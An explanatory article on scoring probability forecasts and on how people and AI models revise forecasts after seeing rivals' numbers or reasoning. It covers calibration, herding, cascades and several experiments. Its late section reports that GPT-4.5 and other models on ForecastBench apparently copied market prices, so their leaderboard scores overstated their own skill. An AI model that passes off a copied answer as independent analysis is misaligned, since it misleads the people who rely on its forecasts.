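# Reading rivals' reasoning to correct forecasts made by people and AI models

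## How forecasts are scored and what an exchange of reasoning is compared with

A probability forecast states how likely a future event is, such as a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates before June. Meteorologists have published such forecasts for decades. Forecasting tournaments now collect them from thousands of people on elections, wars and prices, and large language models answer the same questions. Forecasters often disagree, and an old remedy is to show each of them the others' forecasts and reasoning before asking again. This may help them catch one another's mistakes, but they may also move closer together and become more confident without correcting those mistakes.

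*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes several lines of research as a single procedure. An agent, which can be a person, a committee or a chatbot, states an opinion, receives information that may be relevant, and has a chance to revise. The agent then passes the opinion on, possibly after repeating these steps, either alone or combined with the opinions of others. This procedure covers both a judge who consults one adviser and the Delphi method, in which anonymous panellists answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

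In a forecasting experiment, each forecaster gives a first forecast, usually with a rationale (the written reasons for it). The forecaster then sees rivals' probabilities, their rationales or both, and gives a revised forecast. The researchers take the average or median of the revised forecasts as the crowd forecast. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, ran this procedure with groups of three AI models on 202 yes/no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Each model wrote a probability and a rationale, read those of the other two, and could then change its probability. Deliberation is any exchange in which forecasters read or discuss each other's reasons before revising.

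### Two scores

The most common score comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scheme that gave forecasters no reason to hedge or game the system. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions, and lower scores are better. It runs from 0 for a forecaster who is always certain and right to 1 for one who is always certain and wrong. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Brier added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so the scores in the 1950 paper run from 0 to 2 and must be halved to match the modern scale. In the paper's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.095 on the modern scale. Answering 30% every time would have scored 0.21,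 the best possible score for someone who gives the same probability on every occasion.

Forecasters get their best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. A forecaster who cares only about the Brier score therefore has no reason to move a forecast towards the group's just to agree with it.

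Log loss is also strictly proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and it differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 90% earns a Brier score of 0.81 and a log loss of 2.30. Raising the forecast to 99% increases the Brier score by about a fifth, to 0.98, but doubles the log loss to 4.61. At 100% the log loss is infinite. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping every combined forecast between 5% and 95%. Without such a cap, a few confident misses can decide a comparison, so a result that holds on both scores is safer than one that holds on log loss alone.

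### Accuracy and calibration

Both scores measure overall accuracy, which has two components, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is how well the forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. If 40% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who answers 40% to every question has perfect calibration but no discrimination, a case that *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) singles out.

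In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score accordingly:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Computing the parts starts with sorting the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share for all questions. Both averages give larger groups more weight. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. If a share b of all the events happened, uncertainty equals b(1 − b). *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that this is also the score of answering b every time.

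Murphy's version is exact only when forecasters use a few distinct probabilities. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) give a version that is exact for any set of forecasts and apply it to daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, in the summer of 2016. The forecasting methods they compared included a leading European weather model, the same model after a statistical correction, and a simple statistical model built from past data.

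| Method | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Weather model, corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The correction lowered the weather model's Brier score by 0.034, entirely through better calibration, while discrimination fell. The statistical model scored another 0.026 lower than the corrected weather model with almost the same calibration, so this improvement came mainly from better discrimination. Someone who saw only the Brier scores couldn't tell that the two improvements came from different sources.

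AI forecasters can differ in the same way. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, put 31 tournament questions to twelve language models of the time. GPT-4 had the best Brier score, 0.15, with a miscalibration of 0.075. Falcon-180B had much the lowest miscalibration, 0.027, and a worse Brier score, 0.21. (With 31 questions these figures are rough.)

The distinction between calibration and discrimination matters for deliberation because an overconfident forecaster who moves towards rivals' forecasts nearer 50% may become better calibrated without learning anything about the question. A formula that shrinks extreme forecasts could have the same effect without any rivals. A forecaster who picks up a relevant fact from someone's rationale should improve in discrimination. Studies need to measure calibration to show that it improved, which is harder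 than it looks. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same 86 forecasts in 9, 10 and 11 groups and got three drastically different pictures. Schneider and Schramm compared calibration curves by eye, saw no consistent change after deliberation, and rightly drew no strong conclusion.

### Why individuals can improve while the group learns nothing

Averaging forecasts helps by plain arithmetic. For any set of forecasts on one question,

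crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

where the crowd forecast is the simple average and diversity is the average squared distance of the individual forecasts from it. Aitchison and colleagues write this out for yes/no questions and credit it to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994; social scientists know it as the diversity prediction theorem. The proof takes a line. Each forecaster's error is the distance from the forecast to the average plus the distance from the average to the outcome, and when one squares and averages these, the cross terms cancel.

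Suppose three forecasters say 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, an average of 0.22. The average forecast is 0.6, so diversity, the average squared distance from that forecast, is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06. The average forecast's squared error is 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16, which equals (0.6 − 1)².

Suppose the three now read one another's reasoning and all settle on 0.6. Each scores 0.16, so the average individual score improves from 0.22 to 0.16, while the crowd's score stays the same. If the event had not happened, the average individual score would have improved from 0.42 to 0.36, the same gain of 0.06. Because the gain is the same whatever the outcome, it cannot be evidence that anyone learned anything about the outcome. Not everyone gains, either, since the score of the forecaster who started at 0.9 worsens from 0.01 to 0.16. The identity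 guarantees only that the crowd does no worse than its average member, and *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that this does not make the crowd better than most individuals.

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, apply the identity before and after an exchange and subtract. The change in average individual error equals the change in the crowd's error plus the change in diversity. When forecasters converge, diversity falls, so the average individual's error always falls more, or rises less, than the crowd's. It can even fall while the crowd's rises. If the three forecasters above all settle on 0.55, the average individual's error drops from 0.22 to about 0.20 while the crowd's rises from 0.16 to about 0.20. Pilgrim and Becker checked the relation on 2,236 group trials from six published papers, and diversity fell in 90% of the trials.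 Individual improvement is therefore close to the default result of letting people see each other's answers, and is not impressive on its own.

The exchange improves the crowd's forecast only if it lowers average individual error by more than it lowers diversity. That can be difficult, because diversity contributes a good deal to the crowd's accuracy. Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five AI models, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team used four of the models. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, yet leaving it out lowered the team's score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where constant answers of 50% earn 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts resembled each other, lowered the score by less than 0.1. The researchers computed no confidence intervals and treat the ranking, rather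 than the exact sizes, as the reliable result.

The identity holds exactly for the average forecast under squared error. Many studies use the median instead, and the identity then holds only roughly. Under log loss, the average forecast still never does worse than the typical forecaster (0.51 against 0.61 in the three-forecaster example), but the size of the benefit depends on the outcome.

### Four comparisons

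The obvious baseline for a revised forecast is the forecaster's own first forecast. Comparing the two shows whether the person or model ended up closer to the truth, which may be all that a client of a single forecaster cares about. It doesn't show why the forecast improved, because averaging, second thoughts and real learning can all have that effect.

A tougher benchmark is the plain average of all the first forecasts, which can be computed without any forecaster reading another's reasoning. If the revised forecasts don't beat it, the exchange improved accuracy no more than averaging would have. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 the median forecast of a human tournament crowd, and GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14. Simply averaging its first forecast with the human median would have done better still, scoring 0.13, a small but statistically significant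 advantage.

Another comparison is a second look with no feedback, in which forecasters answer again without seeing anyone else's view. It measures how much people or models correct just because they are asked twice. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) included this condition in an experiment where 144 students in Zurich estimated quantities such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border five times each. Depending on the question, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or only their own last answer. When they saw only their own answer, the group's diversity and error barely changed. This may not hold for AI models, because a second attempt also gives them more computation and often a new instruction to look for mistakes.

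The last comparison is numbers-only feedback, in which forecasters see the same probabilities from the same rivals but not the reasoning. The difference in results between this condition and the one that includes the reasoning is the only direct measure of what reading it contributes. Without this comparison, a researcher may credit an argument with an effect that the probability alone would have had.

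Few experiments include all four comparisons. Schneider and Schramm compared the median revised forecast with the median first forecast, which tests deliberation against simple combination. They had no second-look or numbers-only condition, and in the second round they told each model to review its own reasoning critically as well as its rivals'. Any gain could therefore come from the rationales, the numbers or the self-review. With 202 questions, the smallest changes in log loss they could reliably detect ranged from 0.023 to 0.061, depending on the condition, against typical scores of about 0.5. A null result would not rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

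### Anchoring and herding

Anchoring is one habit that can spoil a revision. It means staying too close to a number already in mind, whether one's own first forecast or one just shown. Pilgrim and Becker derive a standard for "too close" for a forecaster who blends a private estimate with the group's, assuming that the two have independent errors and no known bias. The best weight on one's own estimate is the group's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. A forecaster whose error variance is three times the group's should therefore give the first estimate a weight of one quarter. One who gives it three quarters is anchored, and the resulting revisions will move in the right direction but not far enough. An experimenter can test for anchoring on an outside number by varying it at random and checking whether forecasts follow it even when it carries no information.

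Herding means moving towards others' forecasts by more than their information warrants. It reduces the diversity of forecasts without removing the error they share. Keppo and Satopää (2024), in *Bayesian herd detection for dynamic data*, model a herding forecaster as trying to minimise a mixture of the forecast's error and its distance from everyone else's forecasts. When Lorenz and colleagues showed students each other's estimates, the spread shrank sharply and confidence rose, but the group's error did not fall significantly. This is the pattern one would expect from herding in a group.

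Convergence alone does not prove herding, though. Broughton and Lobo (2017), in *Herding and Anchoring in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, point out that analysts may cluster because they read the same public data and use the same methods. They instead use a test based on whether forecasts land above or below the outcome. An unbiased forecast is equally likely to do either, whether it is higher or lower than the consensus. Herding pulls high forecasts down towards the consensus, so they land below the outcome more than half the time, and pulls low forecasts up, so they land above it more than half the time. Broughton and Lobo found the opposite pattern among analysts predicting a US manufacturing index, who had exaggerated their differences from the consensus.

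A yes/no event ends at 0 or 1, so the test has to measure calibration separately for forecasts above and below the crowd's. When a forecaster said 70% and the crowd said 50%, the events should happen more than 70% of the time if the forecaster herded, because their honest forecast was higher. If the forecaster instead anchored on a first forecast and gave the crowd too little weight, the events should happen less than 70% of the time.

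## When people see only each other's numbers

Suppose two forecasters each give an event a 50% chance, and each then finds evidence that is three times as likely to turn up if the event will happen as if it won't. Each now forecasts 75%. They tell each other these numbers and nothing else. How much should each of them change their forecast?

When two forecasters start at even odds and each arrives at 75%, how far they should move on seeing each other's number depends on where their evidence came from. By Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its strength, which here is 3. If the two found independent pieces of evidence, the combined odds are 9 to 1, and both should say 90%. If both read the same newspaper article, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and neither should move. A forecaster who sees only the rival's 75% can't tell which case applies, but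 a short rationale would usually make it clear. If the rival writes that a key senator has switched sides, a forecaster who hadn't heard this should become more confident, and one who said 75% because of the same senator should not.

### Independent and shared evidence

A simple average of the two forecasts is 75% in both situations. That is correct if both forecasters read the same article, and too cautious if their evidence is independent. If half of many such questions turn out yes, and each forecaster's evidence points the right way three times in four, each forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But if their evidence is independent, the events happen 90% of the time when both say 75%, 10% of the time when both say 25%, and 50% of the time when they split. The average is therefore underconfident when they agree, even though each forecaster is calibrated, and a larger crowd makes the problem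 worse. If five people with independent evidence all say 75%, the correct odds are 243 to 1, a probability above 99%.

Multiplying the odds as if the evidence were independent cures the underconfidence, but it counts the article twice if both forecasters read it. These are the expected Brier scores in the example:

| Forecast | Independent evidence | Same article |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster alone | 0.188 | 0.188 |
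| Average of the two | 0.164 | 0.188 |
| Evidence multiplied | 0.150 | 0.210 |

Multiplying does better than averaging by 0.014 when the evidence is independent and worse by 0.022 when it is shared. For someone who must choose without knowing where the evidence came from, multiplying is the better choice only if the evidence is more than about 62% likely to be independent.

Extremizing is a compromise that pushes an average away from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power above 1. A power of 2 turns 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, while a power of 1.5 gives about 5 to 1, or 84%. The right power depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, so statisticians fit it to past questions and hope that the next crowd resembles the last one. The method also assumes that everyone started from 50%. Suppose the event has a base rate of 10%, and two forecasters each have independent evidence of 3 to 1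 in its favor, which raises each forecast to 25%. Their combined evidence justifies 50%, but extremizing with a power of 2 would move the average in the wrong direction, from 25% down to 10%.

Shared evidence also distorts an average, however many people contribute to it. Asa Palley and Jack Soll analysed this in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019). Suppose many people estimate a politician's share of the vote. All of them have seen a poll that puts it at 40%, and each has also asked around privately. Their private findings average out to the true figure, 60%. If everyone gives the poll and their own findings equal weight, the average estimate is 50%, and adding people doesn't change it because they have all seen the same poll. If they combined their private findings, they could ignore the poll, but each person alone has too little information to do so.

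Palley and Soll's remedy is to also ask people to guess the average of everyone else's estimates. People know that the others saw the poll but don't know what the others heard privately, so these guesses lie closer to the poll than their own estimates do, at 45% on average in this example. The five-point gap between the two averages indicates that the private information points to a higher number than the poll. The simplest correction raises the average estimate by the same five points, from 50% to 55%. This removes half of the error, so a well-chosen extra number can partly substitute for a rationale.

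### How far people move towards an adviser's number

Dates and distances give a cleaner test of how people use someone else's number than probabilities do, because two equally good estimates of a date or distance deserve equal weight. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion, and called this egocentric discounting. They also found that advisers gained a reputation quickly and could lose a good one more easily than gain it.

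In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) measured how much weight people give to another person's estimate. Thirty students dated 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw one estimate per event, drawn at random from other students' answers, and dated the events again, with a bonus for accuracy. The weight on advice is how far a person moved their estimate divided by how far the advice was from their first estimate. Someone who first says 1905, sees 1830 and settles on 1885 has moved 20 years out of 75, a weight of 0.27.

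That was also the average weight in the experiment, and 28 of the 30 students gave advice an average weight below one half. The advisers were about as accurate as the students, and Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best average weight would have been 0.44. Even so, the students' average error fell from 56 years to 45. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut the remaining error by only 3 to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

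Underweighting advice reduces accuracy so little because moving partway towards the advice brings most of the benefit. If two estimates are unbiased and have independent errors of the same size, giving the advice a weight of w leaves w² + (1 − w)² of the original error variance. This is 0.61 at a weight of 0.27 and 0.50 at the ideal weight of 0.5, so the smaller weight achieves about four fifths of the possible reduction.

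Individual trials varied widely around that average, though. Yaniv's students gave the advice a weight of about 0.3 or less in 58% of trials, and weighted the two estimates about equally in only 20%. In four experiments that Soll and Richard Larrick published in 2009, people picked one of the two estimates outright in close to half the cases and averaged them in about a fifth, according to *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015). Picking is usually the worse strategy. If the errors are independent and unbiased, averaging beats even picking the more accurate person's estimate, unless the other person's error variance is more than three times as large.

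People do have some idea of how much they know. In a second experiment, with 48 people, Yaniv compared the half whose first answers were more accurate with the other half. When the advice was far from their own answer, the more accurate half gave it an average weight of 0.17 and the less accurate half gave it 0.49. The less accurate half cut their errors by 27%, compared with 6% for the more accurate half.

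In a third experiment, Yaniv generated the advice by shifting each person's first answer some number of years earlier or later, so it contained no information about the true date. The 76 participants still moved towards it, giving it average weights between 0.23 and 0.38 depending on their knowledge and how far the advice was from their first answer. Their average error barely changed (66 years before, 63 after). People who underuse good advice can evidently also anchor on an uninformative number. The participants did give somewhat more weight to advice that happened to point towards the truth, and Yaniv suggests this may be because they could remember more that supported it.

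According to Yaniv, people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. If so, seeing the adviser's rationale should reduce discounting. Liberman (2011) gives a different explanation. Members of pairs saw their own estimates as more objective than their partner's, and the size of this difference predicted how much they underweighted their partner's estimates. They did so less when they had to compare the objectivity of the two estimates before revising their own. If this explanation is right, a rationale might not help much, because readers could judge it less objective too.

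People may also have good reason to discount advice. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggests that evolution and culture may have favoured trusting one's own information by default, because advisers outside the laboratory can be careless or dishonest. That could justify caution towards a stranger, but it fits less well with a result that Yaniv (2012) also describes: people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If all the opinions, including one's own, are independent and equally good, the others deserve two thirds of the weight when there are two of them and eight ninths when there are eight. People therefore lose more accuracy by sticking to their own answer as the number of other opinions grows.

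In Yaniv's first experiment, over 95% of final answers lay between the person's own estimate and the advice. That is sensible for a date, but not always for a probability. If two forecasters both say 75% based on independent evidence, they should both move to 90%, which no weighted average of their numbers can reach. A forecaster can therefore discount advice far less than Yaniv's students did and still end up underconfident.

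### How a run of yes/no answers can hide evidence

People can also give each other's numbers too much weight, even when everyone reasons correctly. In *A theory of fads, fashion, custom, and cultural change as informational cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how this happens when people decide in turn and see what earlier people chose but not why. For example, suppose people at a meeting take turns telling the group whether they think a merger will go through. The starting odds are even, and each person has independent private evidence that points to the right answer three times in four. Anyone who finds the two answers equally likely flips a coin.

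1. The first person follows their own evidence and says yes. Everyone can infer what the evidence was, so the odds become 3 to 1 in favour.
2. The second person says yes if their evidence agrees. If it disagrees, it cancels the first person's, and they flip a coin. They will therefore say yes 87.5% of the time if the merger is going ahead and 62.5% of the time if it isn't. Their yes is weak evidence, and it raises the odds by a factor of 1.4, to 4.2 to 1.
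3. The third person may have evidence against the merger. It divides the odds by 3, which leaves 1.4 to 1 in favour, so they say yes anyway.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have said yes in any case and learns nothing from it. They face the same odds of 4.2 to 1, and they too say yes whatever their own evidence.

Everyone after them does the same. Even if a hundred people say yes, the odds in favour are still only 4.2 to 1, a probability of 81%. About one such cascade in five is wrong, although the hundred people together have enough private evidence to be almost certain of the right answer. Nobody in the story wants to conform, but the later people's evidence goes unshared because their answers don't depend on it.

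Asking for probabilities instead of yes or no would prevent this failure. A second person with contrary evidence would say 50% instead of flipping a coin, and the third could work out what the second had seen. But the third would have to know how the second arrived at the number. If several people have copied the first person's forecast and the next person treats their forecasts as independent, the next person will count the first person's evidence several times.

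Collecting private first forecasts also helps, because each person's evidence then affects at least one answer. The two best-known experiments on groups that exchange only numbers both started with such forecasts, and their results seem to conflict on whether the exchange helps.

### Why one experiment found no gain and another did

Lorenz and colleagues ran 12 sessions with 12 Zurich students in each, and found that the students' estimates converged without a significant fall in the group's error. They paid students for estimates within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones, and nothing for agreement. The students never met or talked, so any convergence came from seeing each other's numbers alone.

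The researchers also measured how central the truth was among the 12 estimates. Their indicator is 6 if equally many estimates lie on each side of the truth and 0 if all of them lie on one side. It was about one point lower when students saw each other's estimates than when they did not. Someone who consulted such a group would find a tight cluster of confident answers, with the truth closer to its edge or outside it. If they treated the revised answers as 12 independent opinions, they would become far too confident. Extremizing forecasts that had converged in this way would automatically produce the same overconfidence.

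The way the researchers averaged the estimates complicates the finding about error. A few students guessed enormous numbers, so for the length of the Swiss-Italian border, which is 734 km, the median first estimate was 300 km but the ordinary average was 1,959 km. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured the group's error with the geometric mean, which a few huge guesses affect much less. For the border, it was 338 km. But students who saw a group average saw the ordinary one, which was too high on all six questions and drew their mostly low estimates upwards. The group's error fell slightly, especially among these students, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have happened only because of the questions used.

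Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment in 2017, which Becker's *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018) reports in full. They recruited 1,360 people online, showed them pictures, and asked them to estimate things such as the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Participants answered three times and earned money for accuracy. Most belonged to networks of 40 people, in which they saw the average answer of the people directly connected to them before answering again. Thirteen networks were decentralized, meaning everyone had the same number of connections, and 13 were centralized, meaning one randomly chosen person had many more connections than anyone else. The other 320 participants saw nobody else's answers.

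In the decentralized networks, the spread of estimates (the standard deviation) fell by 43%, much as one would expect from the Zurich experiment. Average individual error fell by 23%, though simple convergence could account for most of that. But the error of the group's average also fell by 10%, from 0.69 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first estimates, and the error of the median fell by 12%. Answering more than once does not explain the gain, because people who answered three times on their own reduced their individual errors by only 3%, and their group averages did not change significantly.

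The centralized networks converged just as much, but on average their accuracy did not reliably change. Whether a group improved depended on the first estimate of the person in the middle, who was no better informed than anyone else. When that estimate happened to be on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the average's error fell by 43%, but when it was on the other side, the error rose by 19%.

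Becker explains the results with a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. After each round, person i forms a new estimate

new estimate = αᵢ × own estimate + (1 − αᵢ) × average of neighbours' estimates

where αᵢ is the weight that the person gives their own view. If everyone has the same number of connections and the same α, the estimates draw together around the original average, and the average itself stays where it was. It improves only if more accurate people have a higher α. Suppose the truth is 100, one person says 100 and another says 160, so that the average is 130. If both give their own view half the weight, both end at 130. If the accurate person gives their own view a weight of 0.8 and the other gives theirs 0.4, they move to 112 and 124, and the average falls to 118. Neither knows who is right, but the less accurate one yields more.

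Participants with larger first errors made larger revisions, with a correlation of 0.41. Part of this is automatic, because people with large errors tend to be further from their neighbours and so have further to move. Among people equally far from their neighbours' average, the correlation was still 0.25. The group's average improved most in the decentralized networks where this tendency was strongest. In centralized networks the tendency made no significant difference, presumably because the person in the middle had so much influence.

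In Yaniv's experiments, too, the students who knew more gave advice less weight. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, reanalysed the Zurich data and also found that students closer to the truth revised less. They propose treating people's resistance to others' numbers as a sign of knowledge and using it to improve the group's estimate. This works only where people have some sense of how much they know.

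Becker argues that Lorenz and colleagues found no significant gain because their Zurich experiment was too small. In simulations with the Zurich data, a real improvement could easily have gone undetected, and the model predicts larger improvements in larger groups. This argument is persuasive, given that the group's error in Zurich did fall slightly and the more accurate students did revise less. Unequal influence cannot be the reason, because every student saw the whole group's average or everyone's estimates. In both experiments, seeing other people's numbers greatly reduced the diversity of estimates. The results are also consistent with a modest improvement in the group's average, and Becker's estimate of about 10% is the better guide to its size.

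But equal influence isn't always best. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people and found that the effect of an exchange depends on the spread of first estimates together with how centralized the network is. On the Zurich questions, for example, a few huge guesses pulled the ordinary average so high that it was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21% of cases. Moving towards a randomly chosen person would often have been better than moving towards that average. Probabilities are less prone to this because they can't exceed 100%.

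There is also some doubt about why the less accurate people yield. *Experimental Evidence That Social Learning in Structured Information-Sharing Networks Corrects Anchoring Bias* (Isch and Centola, 2026) found that sharing information in networks reduced anchoring, while people working alone did not change. Its analysis suggests that the likely mechanism is confidence in others rather than self-confidence. If so, a forecaster's willingness to revise a forecast may depend as much on who the rivals appear to be as on how much the forecaster knows. AI models can also gain from seeing only numbers. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), three small models estimated the number of disks in a jar better after seeing each other's answers, though discussion helped them more.

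Nearly all of this evidence about people concerns facts that already existed when they answered, and most of it concerns quantities. Forecasts of yes/no events may behave differently. Becker notes that on yes/no questions, confident people seem to be more accurate only when the majority is already right. When the majority is wrong, confident people are often wrong too, and an exchange could strengthen the error. Suppose two nearly certain forecasters say 10% and an unsure one says 50%. After seeing each other's numbers, the first two keep their forecasts and the third moves to 20%, so the average falls from 23% to 13%. If the event then happens, the exchange has made the average less accurate, because the forecaster closest to the truth was the most willing to change.

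## When AI models see a crowd forecast or a market price

Like Yaniv's students, an AI model can receive advice as a single number with no reasons. The number is usually the median forecast of a human crowd or a price from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Such numbers tend to be accurate, so a model should usually forecast better after seeing one, but it is harder to tell whether the model has added anything to the number.

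### What GPT-4 and Claude 2 did with a human median

Schoenegger and colleagues tested how GPT-4 and Claude 2 respond to a crowd forecast during a Metaculus tournament in late 2023. They asked each model 31 yes/no questions, such as whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before the new year, and repeated each question three times. Each model first gave a range of probabilities, and the researchers scored its midpoint. They then told the model the human crowd's median and asked it to adjust its forecast as appropriate. They also told it that a single forecaster rarely beats a crowd, but that crowds have sometimes been wrong.

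| Model | First forecast | Revised forecast | Average of first forecast and crowd median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

In these Brier scores, seeing the median helped Claude 2, as it did GPT-4, but simple averaging would have helped both models more. All of these differences were statistically significant. The models also became more certain. When the human median fell inside a model's first range, GPT-4 narrowed its range from about 18 points to 14, and Claude 2 from about 12 to 8.

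The further a model's first forecast was from the median, the more the model revised it, with correlations of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. The models therefore responded consistently to the median, but the correlations don't measure how much weight they gave it. The correlation would be 1 whether a model always moved a tenth of the way to the median or nine tenths of the way.

The Brier scores give a better idea of the weight. If a model gives the crowd a weight of w on every question, its revised score is

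(1 − w) × model's first score + w × crowd's score − w(1 − w) × average squared gap between them

For GPT-4, this must equal 0.17 when w is 0 and 0.13 when w is one half, so a revised score of 0.14 implies a weight of about one third. The same calculation for Claude 2 gives about two fifths. These weights are approximate, because the scores are rounded and the calculation assumes that the first forecasts were typically within 30 points of the crowd's. Some of the shortfall could also have arisen because the models weighted the crowd's forecast differently from question to question. Still, it looks as if both models discounted the advice, though a little less than Yaniv's students did, despite instructions that emphasized how hard crowds are to beat.

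The median may have helped for several reasons. The crowd could follow the news, while the two models had no internet access. The models may also have leaned towards yes. In the same researchers' study of twelve models, forecasts averaged 57%, but only 45% of the events happened. A human median would have corrected some of that bias without giving a model any information about a particular question. Also, no model answered a second time without seeing the median, so part of the gain may have come from answering again.

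### How a copied price can look like skill

Newer models have sometimes gone to the other extreme and simply copied the crowd forecast or market price. The evidence comes from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs to compare AI models with people, including superforecasters, who earned that name by being among the most accurate in past forecasting tournaments. When *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, expert forecasters clearly beat the best model.

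Every two weeks, ForecastBench issues 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program writes from regularly updated data on topics such as inflation and riots. The other half are "market" questions, which come from two prediction markets, Polymarket and Manifold, and two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and one run by RAND. For the forecasting platforms, the crowd forecast serves as the market price.

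*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes two leaderboards. On the Baseline leaderboard, models answer the market questions without seeing a price or using tools. On the Tournament leaderboard, models see the price, and entrants can also add web search, train their models further or combine several models. The price is usually about ten days old by the time forecasts are due.

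GPT-4.5 led the Tournament leaderboard on market questions, ahead of several newer models, by staying close to the market prices it was shown. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and the median difference was half a percentage point. On 26 of 122 questions, it gave exactly the market's number. Bastani and colleagues concluded that GPT-4.5 and several other models were copying the prices, and that their scores were weak evidence of their underlying ability. They noted that a model with web access could have done better by looking up a fresher price.

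A high correlation alone does not prove copying. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), examined 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts and found that half the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any two competent forecasters would agree closely. The exact matches are harder to explain that way.

FRI runs a more direct test by giving its own set of models the same questions with and without the price. Dominus compared the results on the Brier Index, ForecastBench's current scale. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50. On market questions, the models typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models made their forecasts worse by departing from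 the price.

Small departures from a well-calibrated price barely affect the expected Brier score, which worsens by the square of the distance from the price. A random error of half a percentage point worsens it by 0.000025, and an error of ten points by 0.01. A model can therefore copy the price, make small changes for no good reason, and score almost as well as the market, while its rationale may read like independent analysis. If a forecaster has seen the price, a good score is evidence of skill only if it is better than the market's score on the same questions.

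Whether AI models copy a market price matters a great deal to anyone combining their forecasts, because treating several copies of one price as independent evidence counts that price several times. It may not matter to someone who only wants an accurate number and has no market to consult.

Withholding the price doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model with web search can find the price itself. Some developers also use prices deliberately. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, 2026) describes an entry from the company Cassi AI in which several models search for information and make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and chooses a probability. On market questions, the system then compares this probability with the price. If the two are far apart, a model reviews the forecast and may change it.

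Cassi's system scored almost 0.01 Brier points better with this review step than without it, which is decent evidence that showing a price to a strong system helps. But that comparison didn't test whether the review beats averaging the system's forecast with the price, which GPT-4 and Claude 2 did not manage to do.

### Have AI models caught up with superforecasters?

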